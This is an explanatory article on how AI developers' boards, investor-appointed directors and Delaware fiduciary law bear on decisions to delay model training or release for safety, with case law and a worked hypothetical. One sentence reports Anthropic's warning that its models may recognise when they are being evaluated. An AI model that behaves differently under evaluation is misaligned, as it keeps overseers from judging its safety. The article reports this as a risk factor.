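# Investor board seats, directors' duties and safety delays at AI companies

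## What a board decides when safety work delays a product

A safety delay is a decision to postpone, restrict or stop the training, release or sale of an AI system because of the harm it might do. OpenAI made several such decisions in 2026. When a developer delays a product, it soon loses sales, and its share price may fall. The delay reduces the chance of an accident, but that accident might never have happened anyway, and it would mostly hurt people who own no shares in the developer.

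The company's board of directors, a small group that oversees the executives, has legal authority over that choice. An American company chooses which state's law governs its board, and most large ones choose Delaware, according to *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024). OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations.

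### Who runs a company

A company's stockholders own it through their shares. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, they normally meet once a year to elect directors. Each share usually carries one vote, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide Basics to Yearly Stock Holder Meetings*, but a company can set a different rule in its founding document, called the certificate of incorporation or charter. In 1977 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a charter that gave a stockholder one vote per share for the first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares after that.

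Stockholders' main role is to elect the directors. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the business or directs the people who manage it, unless the charter provides otherwise. A stockholder who wants a model on sale sooner therefore cannot order anyone to release it. The law textbook at OpenCasebook likewise says that stockholders do not run the business, though they may like to think they do. They can replace the directors, however, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove one before the term is up without giving a reason.

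A board decides by majority vote of the directors present, and more than half the board must be present, unless the charter or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) require more. On a board of seven, four directors are enough for a meeting, and three of those four can carry a decision. The board can also delegate a subject such as safety to a committee, which may have as few as one member and can use most of the board's powers if the board grants them.

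*The Delaware Way*, a guide from the State of Delaware, lists long-term plans and strategy among the board's decisions, along with hiring and firing senior executives. A few large transactions, such as most mergers, also need the stockholders' consent. The chief executive and the managers under them handle the rest, including the day-to-day work of training models, setting prices and signing contracts. If the directors dislike how the managers are doing this, the strongest measure they can take is to dismiss them. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

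### Why this year's share price matters

A company's charter sets out the rights of each class of shares. Founders and staff usually hold common stock, which carries a vote and a claim on whatever remains after everyone else has been paid. Investors in a young company more often buy preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock for payment when the company is sold or closes down, and often carries special voting rights.

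Suppose a fund pays $100m for preferred stock that amounts to a tenth of a company, with the right to get its money back first. If a buyer later pays $300m for the company, the fund takes $100m and the common holders share the other $200m. With common stock, the fund would have received $30m. If the sale price is above $1bn, the fund does better to convert its shares into common stock and take its tenth. Preferred holders therefore have some protection against a low sale price that common holders lack.

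Classes can also separate votes from money. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes through the classes in the document that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public:

- Class A, the stock that the public buys, has votes and a claim on profits.
- Class N, which Google and Amazon hold, has the claim on profits and no votes.
- Class T has no claim on profits. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elect directors.
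- Class F is a single share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.
- Class E gives employees votes on special matters and no claim on profits.

A private company raises money in funding rounds by selling new shares to investors at an agreed price. That price multiplied by the total number of shares is the company's valuation. It is an estimate based on what the latest investors paid for a small part of the company, and it can change quickly. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183bn in September 2025 to around $350bn that November, when Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5bn and Nvidia up to $10bn, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). An investment of $10bn would have bought about 5.5% of the company at the September valuation and about 2.9% at the November one, so the higher valuation let existing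 owners give up less of the company for the same money. An executive who plans to raise money therefore has a reason to want a new model released before the funding round.

The investors have their own deadlines. A venture fund raises money from backers such as pension funds and universities, buys shares in young companies, and has to return the proceeds by a set date, often about ten years after it starts. A fund can wait out a bad year early on, but near the end it has to find a buyer for its shares, and the price that matters is the one it can get then.

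Staff are in a similar position, because AI companies pay them partly in shares. Private company shares have no open market, so employees generally wait for the company to arrange a sale at a price agreed with outside buyers. A delay just before such a sale directly costs them money. TIME counted OpenAI's staff, "who held valuable equity", among those who pressed for Altman's return in 2023.

A public listing, or initial public offering (IPO), ends the wait and gives the company a market price every trading day. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it sold shares at $83; they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares in the offering, so each dollar on the offer price was worth at least $23m to them. Listing also brings in buyers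 who never agreed to support a safety mission. Months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some of them might pay less for the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' financial interests.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive its customers' usage and hence its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Its customers can leave quickly. Many of the largest have no long contract, and two customers supplied almost a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, from the Swedish business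 site Dagens PS. But Anthropic has committed $111bn to Google, $110bn to Amazon and $31bn to Microsoft for computing, and it owes the money "regardless of actual usage", in the wording that thezvi reproduces from press coverage of the draft filing. A company with such commitments can lose sales during a delay without saving much of the cost.

Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that there is a clear economic advantage in having the best model on the market for longer, but that the more time researchers spend testing a finished model, the more confident they can be that it is safe to launch. He called the two "at least theoretically in tension". Wang and Soni reported that some analysts think no leading developer would slow down if that might give rivals an advantage. That looks too strong, since OpenAI stopped a planned launch that same week. On the day of Anthropic's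 listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He would lose some credibility by breaking this public promise, but it does not bind the directors, who can replace him.

### Kinds of safety delay and who decides them

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October 2026, on safety grounds, according to Dagens PS. A postponed release like this is the simplest kind of safety delay, since the model exists and customers have to wait for it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors,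 oversees the result. The committee can halt a release that the leadership considers safe, as the blogger jeanne-s (2026) notes in a guide to the two companies' governance. These roles may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a release that the company justifies partly on the ground of marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy as it stood in early 2026. The argument is that rivals' models already pose much of the danger and the developer's own would add little. An executive's decision to delay a release does not require their approval under this rule.

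A developer can also release a model to some customers and not others, or switch off its most dangerous abilities for the general public. Anthropic's listing document mentions "trusted access programs" of this sort, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Restricted access costs less than a full postponement because some revenue still comes in. Executives normally make this decision alone, because a company can't hold a board meeting every time it judges whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic says it makes such judgements regularly, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

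Safety work can also stop training, before there is a product to sell. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two danger levels in OpenAI's framework help explain why a developer would do this. A model at the "High" level may not go to customers until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Engineers and executives can stop a run within hours, and may have to, but pausing the company's main training run for months changes the plan that the board approved.

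The last kind is a refused contract, where the developer turns down a customer or a use. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is the best-known example. jeanne-s found no sign in the company's statements that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had taken part, and concluded that Amodei seemed to have made the decision. The evidence is thin, because companies rarely publish what their boards discuss. But the conclusion fits the usual division of labour, in which executives choose customers and directors hear about it when the customer is a government or the sum is very large.

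Delaware's statute does not specify which safety delays the board must decide and which management can. In practice, the size of a delay probably matters more than its type. A two-week hold for extra tests is routine management. Six months without the flagship model would disrupt the year's revenue forecast and perhaps the next funding round, and a chief executive who imposed that delay without asking the board would take a considerable personal risk.

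### An invented case

A hypothetical developer is worth $500bn, the value investors put on OpenAI in October 2025. It has finished a new model, but its safety staff want to delay the release for six months of further testing and repair, and the chief executive has asked the board to decide. The delay would reduce the company's value by about $20bn, or 4%, and lower the chance that the model causes a severe accident.

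| | Release now | Hold for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the company's value from the timing alone | none | about −$20bn |
| Chance of a severe accident | 3% | 1% |
| Cost of an accident to the company | $300bn | $300bn |
| Cost of an accident to outsiders | $3tn | $3tn |

The outsiders are people and businesses that own no shares in the developer. Economists call a cost to people who had no part in the decision an externality, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein treat such costs as the central difficulty in leaving AI safety to companies. One director is a partner in a venture fund that invested in the developer and must return money to its own backers within three years.

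A real board would have less precise figures than these. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic warned investors that its models may be aware when it is evaluating them, which limits its ability to judge how safe they are. A director in that position would see a range of estimates and hear the safety staff disagree about them. If the numbers are held fixed, as in this example, how the directors should decide depends on who chose them, whom they must serve, and over what period they should count the returns.

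## Who appoints the directors, and what an investor's seat can block

The venture partner in the invented case has one vote. If the board has seven members, four of the others can hold the model back for six months even if she votes against it. She may have more power, depending on what her fund negotiated when it invested.

A small investor rarely has enough votes to elect a director on its own. In the usual kind of election, each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, so a stockholder with 51% of the votes can fill every seat and one with 20% may fill none. A small investor who wants a board seat therefore has to negotiate for it.

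### Seats, observers and vetoes

Two documents usually create an investor-appointed seat. The charter gives the holders of preferred stock the right to elect one director on their own, and a voting agreement among the stockholders commits them to elect whomever a named fund proposes. Under Delaware's statute, only the class that elected such a director can remove her without cause, so a founder who owns most of the common stock can't vote her out for opposing him. But her vote normally counts the same as any other director's.

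A board observer attends meetings under a contract with the company. Observers hear the discussion and read the board papers, so they would learn of a planned safety delay early, but they can't vote and don't count towards a quorum. The board can usually ask them to leave while it takes legal advice.

An investor's veto can be written into the company's charter or an investors' agreement. A veto in the charter typically requires the preferred shareholders to approve a sale of the company or the issue of shares that rank ahead of theirs. In an investors' agreement, the company promises not to take certain steps unless the investor's director agrees. These steps tend to be similar across American venture deals and include taking out large loans, making deals with insiders, hiring or firing top executives, and changing the line of business.

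All of these are actions, whereas holding back a finished model is a decision not to act, so an ordinary list would give the venture partner no veto over it. But a delay can lead to a step that is on the list. Suppose six months without the new model leave the company $10bn short, and the chief executive wants to borrow the money. If a loan of that size needs the venture partner's approval, she can refuse it, or press for an earlier release before she agrees. A veto over dismissing the chief executive could matter even more, because she could use it to protect one who ignores the board's decisions on safety.

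### The Moelis case and section 122(18)

Changing a company's charter normally takes a stockholder vote, and the charter is public, whereas an investors' agreement can stay private and the board can sign it without asking the other stockholders. The Delaware courts considered how much of its authority a board may sign away in such an agreement in a case about Moelis & Company, an investment bank. When the bank listed in 2014, it agreed to get written consent from its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking any of 18 kinds of action, which covered much of what a board does.

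A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company cases, struck down the consent requirements because Delaware's statute puts the board in charge unless the charter provides otherwise, and these limits were in a contract. The judge thought the bank could have given its founder many of the same rights through its charter.

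Venture lawyers had for decades drafted lists of actions that a company must clear with an investor first. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, in force since August 2024, lets a company promise a current or future stockholder that it will seek their approval before taking certain actions, or that it will take or avoid particular steps. The board must think the company is getting enough in return, and the contract can't contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. The directors' fiduciary duties still apply.

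In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 Moelis ruling because the pension fund had sued too late. It held that the disputed terms were at most voidable, meaning a court could set them aside if someone challenged them in time. The statute now permits most of what the 2024 ruling prohibited. An AI developer could presumably use section 122(18) to promise an investor a say over model releases or pauses in training. No leading developer has announced such a promise, but a private company need not publish its agreements with investors.

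### Anthropic's investor director

Spark Capital, a venture firm, led Anthropic's $450m funding round in May 2023, and its general partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $450M from Spark, Google, Salesforce* (2023). Until the company went public, the preferred shareholders elected one director, and Razavi held that seat. An unpublished investors' agreement lists matters that could require approval by either that director or 61% of the board.

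On a board of seven, 61% comes to 4.27 directors, so five would have to agree. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to elect a majority gave it four seats, or 57%. Those four directors could outvote Razavi on ordinary business, including a decision to hold back a model. On a listed matter, they also needed the vote of Razavi, Dario Amodei or his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. A bare majority also falls short of 61% on a board of five, where three directors make 60%, and on any larger board with an odd number of seats. It isn't clear whether anyone chose 61% for this reason.

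Razavi could not block a listed matter alone either, since five of the other six directors could approve it without her. The rule would have mattered most if the trust's four directors had fallen out with the founders. If the four had wanted to replace Dario Amodei for refusing a safety delay, and the agreement covered dismissing the chief executive, as such agreements often do, they would have needed the consent of Spark's partner, Amodei's sister or Amodei himself. The trust could not have bypassed this requirement, because it elects and removes directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

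When a company lists, its preferred stock normally turns into common stock and loses its special rights. None of the five classes of stock in Anthropic's prospectus gives outside investors a director of their own. The trust elects four directors, and the holders of Class F and Class A stock elect the other three. In the draft that Reuters saw, those three were to be Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and someone not yet named, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

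Razavi was still on the board when trading began, and was the only investor on it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital’s playbook*. But her position is weaker than it was. If she holds the third of those seats, she needs the founders' support to keep it, because their single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote. The 61% rule has probably lapsed too, since such agreements usually end when a company lists, although press coverage of the prospectus leaves this unclear.

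The first draft of the listing document left control with the trust, and a later amendment added the founders' share, Class F, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority normally decides. If there is no majority, its votes are generally cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. Dario Amodei therefore doesn't control the 50.1% by himself, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* notes.

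The founders also own Class A shares, which give each founder another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Combined with Class F, that makes about 61% if all seven vote the same way, though they don't have to vote their own shares in line with Class F. The founders also help choose the candidates. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee, and the company has put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

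Later investors put in far more than Spark's whole round had raised but got no seat. The investment firm Iconiq, for example, has invested $6.1bn. Anthropic also wanted to keep every venture firm at or below 2% of the company so that none would have outsized control, according to one of Newcomer's sources for *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table*. Lightspeed held slightly more than that by the time of the listing. Newcomer also reports that venture firms turned Anthropic down for years because of its unusual structure and its focus on safety. Spark probably got its seat because it invested when few other firms would, whereas by 2025 Anthropic could choose among investors and offer them less.

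### Why Amazon, Google and Microsoft have no seats

Amazon and Google together own about 28.4% of Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13bn and agreed to put in up to $20bn more, and Google has committed up to $40bn, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Neither company has a director on Anthropic's board. Their Class N stock carries a vote only where the law requires one, for example on a charter change that would harm Class N itself. Shares sold to an unrelated buyer generally become Class A and regain their votes.

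Google had accepted similar terms before. Court papers from the US government's case against its search business showed in 2025 that it owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, board seat or board observer.

Competition law largely explains why a company would invest $13bn without asking for a director. The Clayton Act, a 1914 American statute, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, with some exceptions for small overlaps. The competition agencies also apply the ban when a company sends different people to represent it on each board. Google sells its Gemini models against Anthropic's Claude, so a Google executive on Anthropic's board would be an obvious target for enforcement.

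Merger rules also give investors a reason to avoid voting stock and board seats. A large purchase of voting stock may require the buyer to notify the US antitrust agencies and wait for clearance, while a purchase of non-voting stock generally does not. An exemption covers passive holdings of up to 10% of the votes, but an investor that wants a board seat doesn't qualify as passive. In Britain, the competition authority can review a deal that gives the buyer "material influence" over a company, and it counts board representation as evidence of that influence.

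Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor in November 2023, yet it had almost no warning that the board was about to dismiss Altman. When he returned, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining the partnership. It told OpenAI that the role was no longer necessary because the new board had made enough progress, and it did not mention the regulators. The press had expected Apple to take a similar seat, but it did not, and OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners instead.

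In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department told the court hearing Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that the Clayton Act's ban on competitors sharing directors can also cover board observers. A large technology company would now take a legal risk if it sent an observer to a rival's board meetings to get early news of a safety delay. It can still ask for the same information in a commercial contract.

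### Companies where a founder's votes decide

Founders hold enough votes to decide who sits on the board at Meta, at Alphabet, which owns Google, and at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, so seats reserved for investors hardly matter there. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025 with roughly 13% of its shares, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half of Alphabet's votes through a similar class of shares. SpaceX's listing in 2026 concentrated power in Elon Musk, as The Straits Times notes.

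Founder control can protect a safety delay. Zuckerberg could hold back a model for a year, and no investor could remove him for it. But he could also release a model over his directors' objections and replace any who kept objecting. Anthropic's seven founders share their power, so four of them have to agree before they can remove a director, and they can't remove the trust's four directors.

A founder can also keep control while selling shares. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give stockholders one new non-voting Class C share for each share they own. After a dividend like this, a founder with 13% of a company's shares and 61% of its votes would hold half his shares as non-voting stock. He could sell that half, keep 6.5% of the company and still have 61% of the votes. A stockholder challenged Meta's plan in the Court of Chancery within a week. The Legal 500 expects Meta to do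 better there than Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders are in the same court because they tried to strengthen their control seven years after listing. Zuckerberg's votes, by contrast, were already in Meta's charter. That difference in timing also helps explain why Anthropic created Class F before it sold any shares to the public.

Outside stockholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, but these are normally advisory, and a controlling founder can defeat them. In 2024 investors asked both Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that generative AI spreads misinformation, and each proposal won roughly a sixth of the votes. Outsiders at Meta could have cast at most 39% of the votes, so over 40% of the votes outside Zuckerberg's control supported the proposal. At Apple, which has one vote per share, a proposal that year for a report on the company's use of AI won 37.5%.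 It also failed, but a company has more reason to respond to such a result when its managers can lose a vote.

Ignoring such proposals can be expensive. For years Meta resisted stockholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns on that subject. A board answerable to outside investors might not have avoided the bill, since those investors were also earning money from the products involved.

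Stockholders can sue, but usually only on the company's behalf, and they generally have to show first that the directors could not judge the claim fairly themselves. In March 2025 Delaware limited the internal records that stockholders can demand and made it easier for companies to protect deals with a controlling stockholder from challenge. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum holding, of up to 3% of its shares, for investors who want to sue on its behalf. At a company worth $1tn, 3% would be $30bn, a stake very few investors could assemble.

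### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal, but never published the board's membership. After the sale, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more autonomy. They wanted independent governance under the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the systems they hoped to build.

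Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's managers told staff in 2021 that the talks had failed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models.

The founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave. Google owned the company and paid its costs, and no director or trustee had a separate right to insist on the change. The comparison with Anthropic suggests that founders have to settle who appoints the board before they give up control of it. Even so, Anthropic altered its arrangement in its founders' favour in the months before listing.

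### Who appoints and removes directors now

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) defines directors' accountability to investors as the investors' power to replace the directors. By that definition, no outside investor acting alone can now hold a director to account at any of the five developers below.

| Developer | Who elects and removes the directors | Who can decide the result | Largest outside investors |
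|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four seats | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Amazon and Google, with no vote |
| Anthropic, three seats | Holders of Class A and Class F stock | The seven founders, with 50.1% through Class F | Amazon and Google, with no ordinary vote |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | The Foundation's own board | Microsoft, with no director of its own |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's stockholders, who elect Alphabet's board | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Investment funds, which the founders can outvote |
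| Meta | Meta's stockholders | Zuckerberg | Investment funds, which he can outvote |
| xAI | SpaceX's stockholders, who elect SpaceX's board | Musk | Investors whom he can outvote |

The founders' control over three of Anthropic's board seats could end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A holders would then elect those three directors alone. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so an investor who had bought most of the Class A stock would probably need more than one annual meeting to replace all three directors.

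## Whom an investor-appointed director must serve

An investor can choose a director but can't give her orders. Once she joins the board, she owes her duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, as every other director does. People sometimes conclude from this that a board may not approve a costly safety delay. Their argument runs:

1. Directors must serve the stockholders.
2. Stockholders want their shares to be worth as much as possible.
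3. A safety delay makes the shares worth less.
4. Directors must therefore refuse the delay.

Delaware judges rarely check whether a delay lowered the company's value unless most of the directors had a personal stake in the decision, so the conclusion rarely has legal force. The rules below apply to ordinary corporations, but directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI's operating company, have more room to weigh other people's interests.

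### Which stockholders come first

*In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), a Delaware Court of Chancery decision on the sale of a translation software company, explains directors' duties in unusual detail. Laster wrote that directors must try, in good faith and on an informed basis, to maximise the corporation's value for its "residual claimants", the people who take whatever remains after the company has met its fixed obligations. These are normally the common stockholders. Directors may treat employees, customers or the public well, but only as a way of ultimately serving the stockholders. In an ordinary corporation, then, the $3tn that an accident would cost outsiders in the invented case counts only to the extent that it would hurt the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws.

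Directors can serve the stockholders without obeying them. Laster collected earlier rulings in which Delaware judges refused to make directors follow the wishes of a majority of stockholders. In one, the court wrote that directors "are not thermometers" for stockholders' changing moods. The board also chooses the time frame for pursuing the company's goals.

The venture partner's own fund holds preferred stock, whose special rights are contract rights. The company has to honour them, but the directors have no further duty to make them more valuable. Where preferred and common holders want different things and the board has a choice, it should generally favour the common holders. Some scholars think directors should instead maximise the combined value of both kinds of stock. Laster rejected that approach, partly because it gives no reason to count preferred holders' contract rights but not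 those of lenders, employees and customers.

### How closely a judge looks

Directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. A director who voted on the six-month hold without asking for the safety staff's test results would be careless. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company instead of for themselves or someone else. A director who voted to release the model because her fund wanted to sell its shares that spring would be disloyal, even if she had read the results carefully.

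These duties describe how directors ought to behave. When a stockholder sues, the judge applies a separate test, which Laster noted is always easier for directors to meet than the duty itself. Which test applies depends mainly on whether the directors had conflicts of interest.

| Test | When it applies | What the judge asks |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | A majority of the directors who decided were disinterested and independent | Was there a rational business reason? |
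| Enhanced scrutiny | The board is resisting a takeover or selling the company | Were the directors' motives proper and their actions reasonable? |
| Entire fairness | Conflicts left no disinterested and independent majority | Can the directors prove that both the process and the price were fair? |

A decision to hold back a model would normally fall under the business judgment rule, so a judge would presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was good for the company. A stockholder who can't disprove any of this loses unless the decision had no conceivable rational basis. Directors who delay a model can argue that an accident might drive away customers, bring lawsuits or lead the government to restrict the company's products.

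The invented case shows how much discretion this leaves directors. The hold costs the company about $20bn, and cutting the chance of a $300bn accident by two percentage points is worth only $6bn to it, so the stockholders lose $14bn. But if the directors believed the hold would cut the chance by seven points, they would value it at $21bn, more than it costs. Nobody can measure the chance of a severe AI accident that precisely, and a judge has no good reason to prefer one informed estimate to another.

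The directors do have to believe their own estimate. If the minutes showed that all seven accepted the two-point figure, agreed that the stockholders would be $14bn worse off, and approved the hold purely for the sake of outsiders, a stockholder's lawyer would have the evidence that such cases usually lack.

### Openly putting stockholders second

Henry Ford once gave that kind of evidence. He owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company, and in 1916 he stopped its special dividends although it had a surplus of more than $100m. He said he wanted to employ more men and sell cheaper cars, so that more people could share in the benefits of his industrial system. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% and had started a rival car company, sued him. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919) the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19m. It said that a business corporation exists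 primarily for its stockholders' profit and that its directors can't make the public's benefit their main purpose. But the court also let Ford build his new factories, because it said judges are not business experts.

Ford would probably have done better if he had given a commercial reason for keeping the cash. He could have said that he needed it to cut prices and build more factories, which is a plausible way to win customers, but his own testimony made that defence harder.

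Delaware's closest equivalent is Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, and ran it largely as a community service. Almost all the advertisements were free. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 in a deal that cost it $32m, and three years later it launched a competing site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, and when it refused they took three steps against it as directors:

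- They staggered the elections to the three-person board so that the seats no longer came up together. eBay had been able to fill one seat by giving all its votes to a single candidate, and now it couldn't. Chandler applied the business judgment rule and let the change stand, because the two men would control the board either way.
- They adopted a rights plan, which deterred eBay from buying more shares and made its existing ones harder to sell. Chandler applied enhanced scrutiny and cancelled the plan.
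- They offered one new share for every five on which a stockholder gave craigslist the first chance to buy. The two men accepted their own offer, eBay declined it, and its stake fell to 24.9%. Because they were on both sides of the deal, Chandler required them to prove entire fairness, and they failed.

The men had defended the rights plan as a way to protect craigslist's policies after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs. Haas (2010) reported in *Delaware Chancery Rescinds Poison Pill at Craigslist* that the court found the men had failed to prove craigslist had the distinctive culture they described. The law firm Morris James concluded in *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* (2010) that anyone who wants to run a company as a hobby should not take investors' money.

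Both judgments are narrower than the rule they are often cited for, that a board must maximise profit. In each case, a controlling stockholder or pair of stockholders used the board's powers in a way that hurt a particular minority holder. eBay never asked the court to make craigslist charge for more advertisements, and Chandler did not order it. A hold on a new model affects every share alike, so it is closer to the free advertisements, which the court did not disturb, than to the rights plan. The danger for directors is stating on the record that they know stockholders will lose by the decision and that they have no business reason for it.

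### Duties to a company and to a fund

The venture partner also owes duties to her fund. The Delaware Supreme Court dealt with this kind of double role in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, which owned just over half of UOP, bought the rest for $21 a share. Two Signal officers who sat on UOP's board had used UOP's information to work out that the purchase could be good for Signal even at $24, and they didn't tell UOP's other directors. The court held that a person who serves two companies owes each of them full loyalty, so the venture partner's job at the fund doesn't reduce her duty to the company. She should do what is best for both, or take no part in the matter.

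A second role doesn't create a conflict at every board meeting. If a hold would benefit both the fund and the common stockholders, the venture partner can vote for it without difficulty. If their interests differ, she should tell the other directors what her fund stands to gain or lose, including the date by which it must return money to its backers. She can then recuse herself, which means leaving the discussion and not voting. If she stays and votes, her duty is the same as before, but the disclosure lets the other directors give her advice less weight.

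A fund with a director on the board will want to know about a planned delay. Delaware judges have generally allowed an investor's director to share board papers with the investor if everyone understood that she sat on the board as its representative, though a confidentiality agreement can narrow this. Once the company's shares trade publicly, a fund that learns of an unannounced delay generally can't trade on it. The company has more reason for caution if the investor is a competitor. Skadden's *The eBay Decision* (2010) quotes Chandler's view that craigslist could legitimately stop a competitor from unilaterally putting a director on the board, since that director might pass on confidential information. An AI developer could give the same reason for refusing a board seat to an investor that builds rival models.

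### The sale of Trados

Venture funds began investing in Trados in 2000, hoping it would go public. By 2004 its revenue was growing, but the funds wanted to get out. Sameer Gandhi, a Trados director and a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, told his colleagues there that they could hope to recover only part of their money. He said at the trial that time was his scarcest resource and he would rather spend it on a new company that might become the next Google.

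The board replaced the chief executive, turned down a $40m offer from a competitor, SDL, and promised senior managers a share of the price if they sold the company. The new chief executive, Joseph Campbell, soon produced a record quarterly profit of $1.1m and presented a three-year plan for staying independent. By his account, the directors discussed the plan for about fifteen minutes, and none of the funds wanted to pay for it. SDL bought Trados for $60m in July 2005.

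The preferred stockholders had a claim to the first $57.9m of any sale price, including unpaid dividends. The managers' payment came out before that.

| Who received the $60m | With the managers' payment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | $7.8m | nothing |
| Preferred stockholders | $52.2m | $57.9m |
| Common stockholders | nothing | $2.1m |

The common stockholders would have received nothing at any price up to about $66.5m. Campbell and the chief technology officer, who both sat on the board, owned common stock or options to buy it, which would have given them a reason to hold out for more. The payment gave them a reason to accept the offer instead. A holder of about 5% of the common stock sued, arguing that the board should have kept the company going. *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013)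 describes this division of the money as common in sales of venture-backed companies.

Laster found that all but one of the seven directors had a conflict. The two managers stood to gain personally from the sale, and Campbell's $2.34m was at least 23% of his wealth. Gandhi and two other directors were partners at funds that owned preferred stock. A sixth, Joseph Prang, had invested in Sequoia's funds and ran another company that Sequoia backed, and he received about $220,000 from the sale through his own preferred stock. The business judgment rule therefore didn't apply, and the directors had to prove that the sale was entirely fair.

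The directors' process was poor. They had no committee to represent the common holders, sought no outside opinion on whether the deal was fair to them, and gave them no separate vote. The one director without a conflict testified before the trial that the difference between common and preferred stock had only come up because of the lawsuit. He later changed his account, and Laster didn't believe the new version.

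The directors still won, because Laster found that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, which made nothing a fair price for its holders to receive. Campbell's plan was viable, but it had no realistic chance of raising the company's value above what the preferred holders were owed, and that sum kept growing because their stock earned a cumulative dividend of 8% a year.

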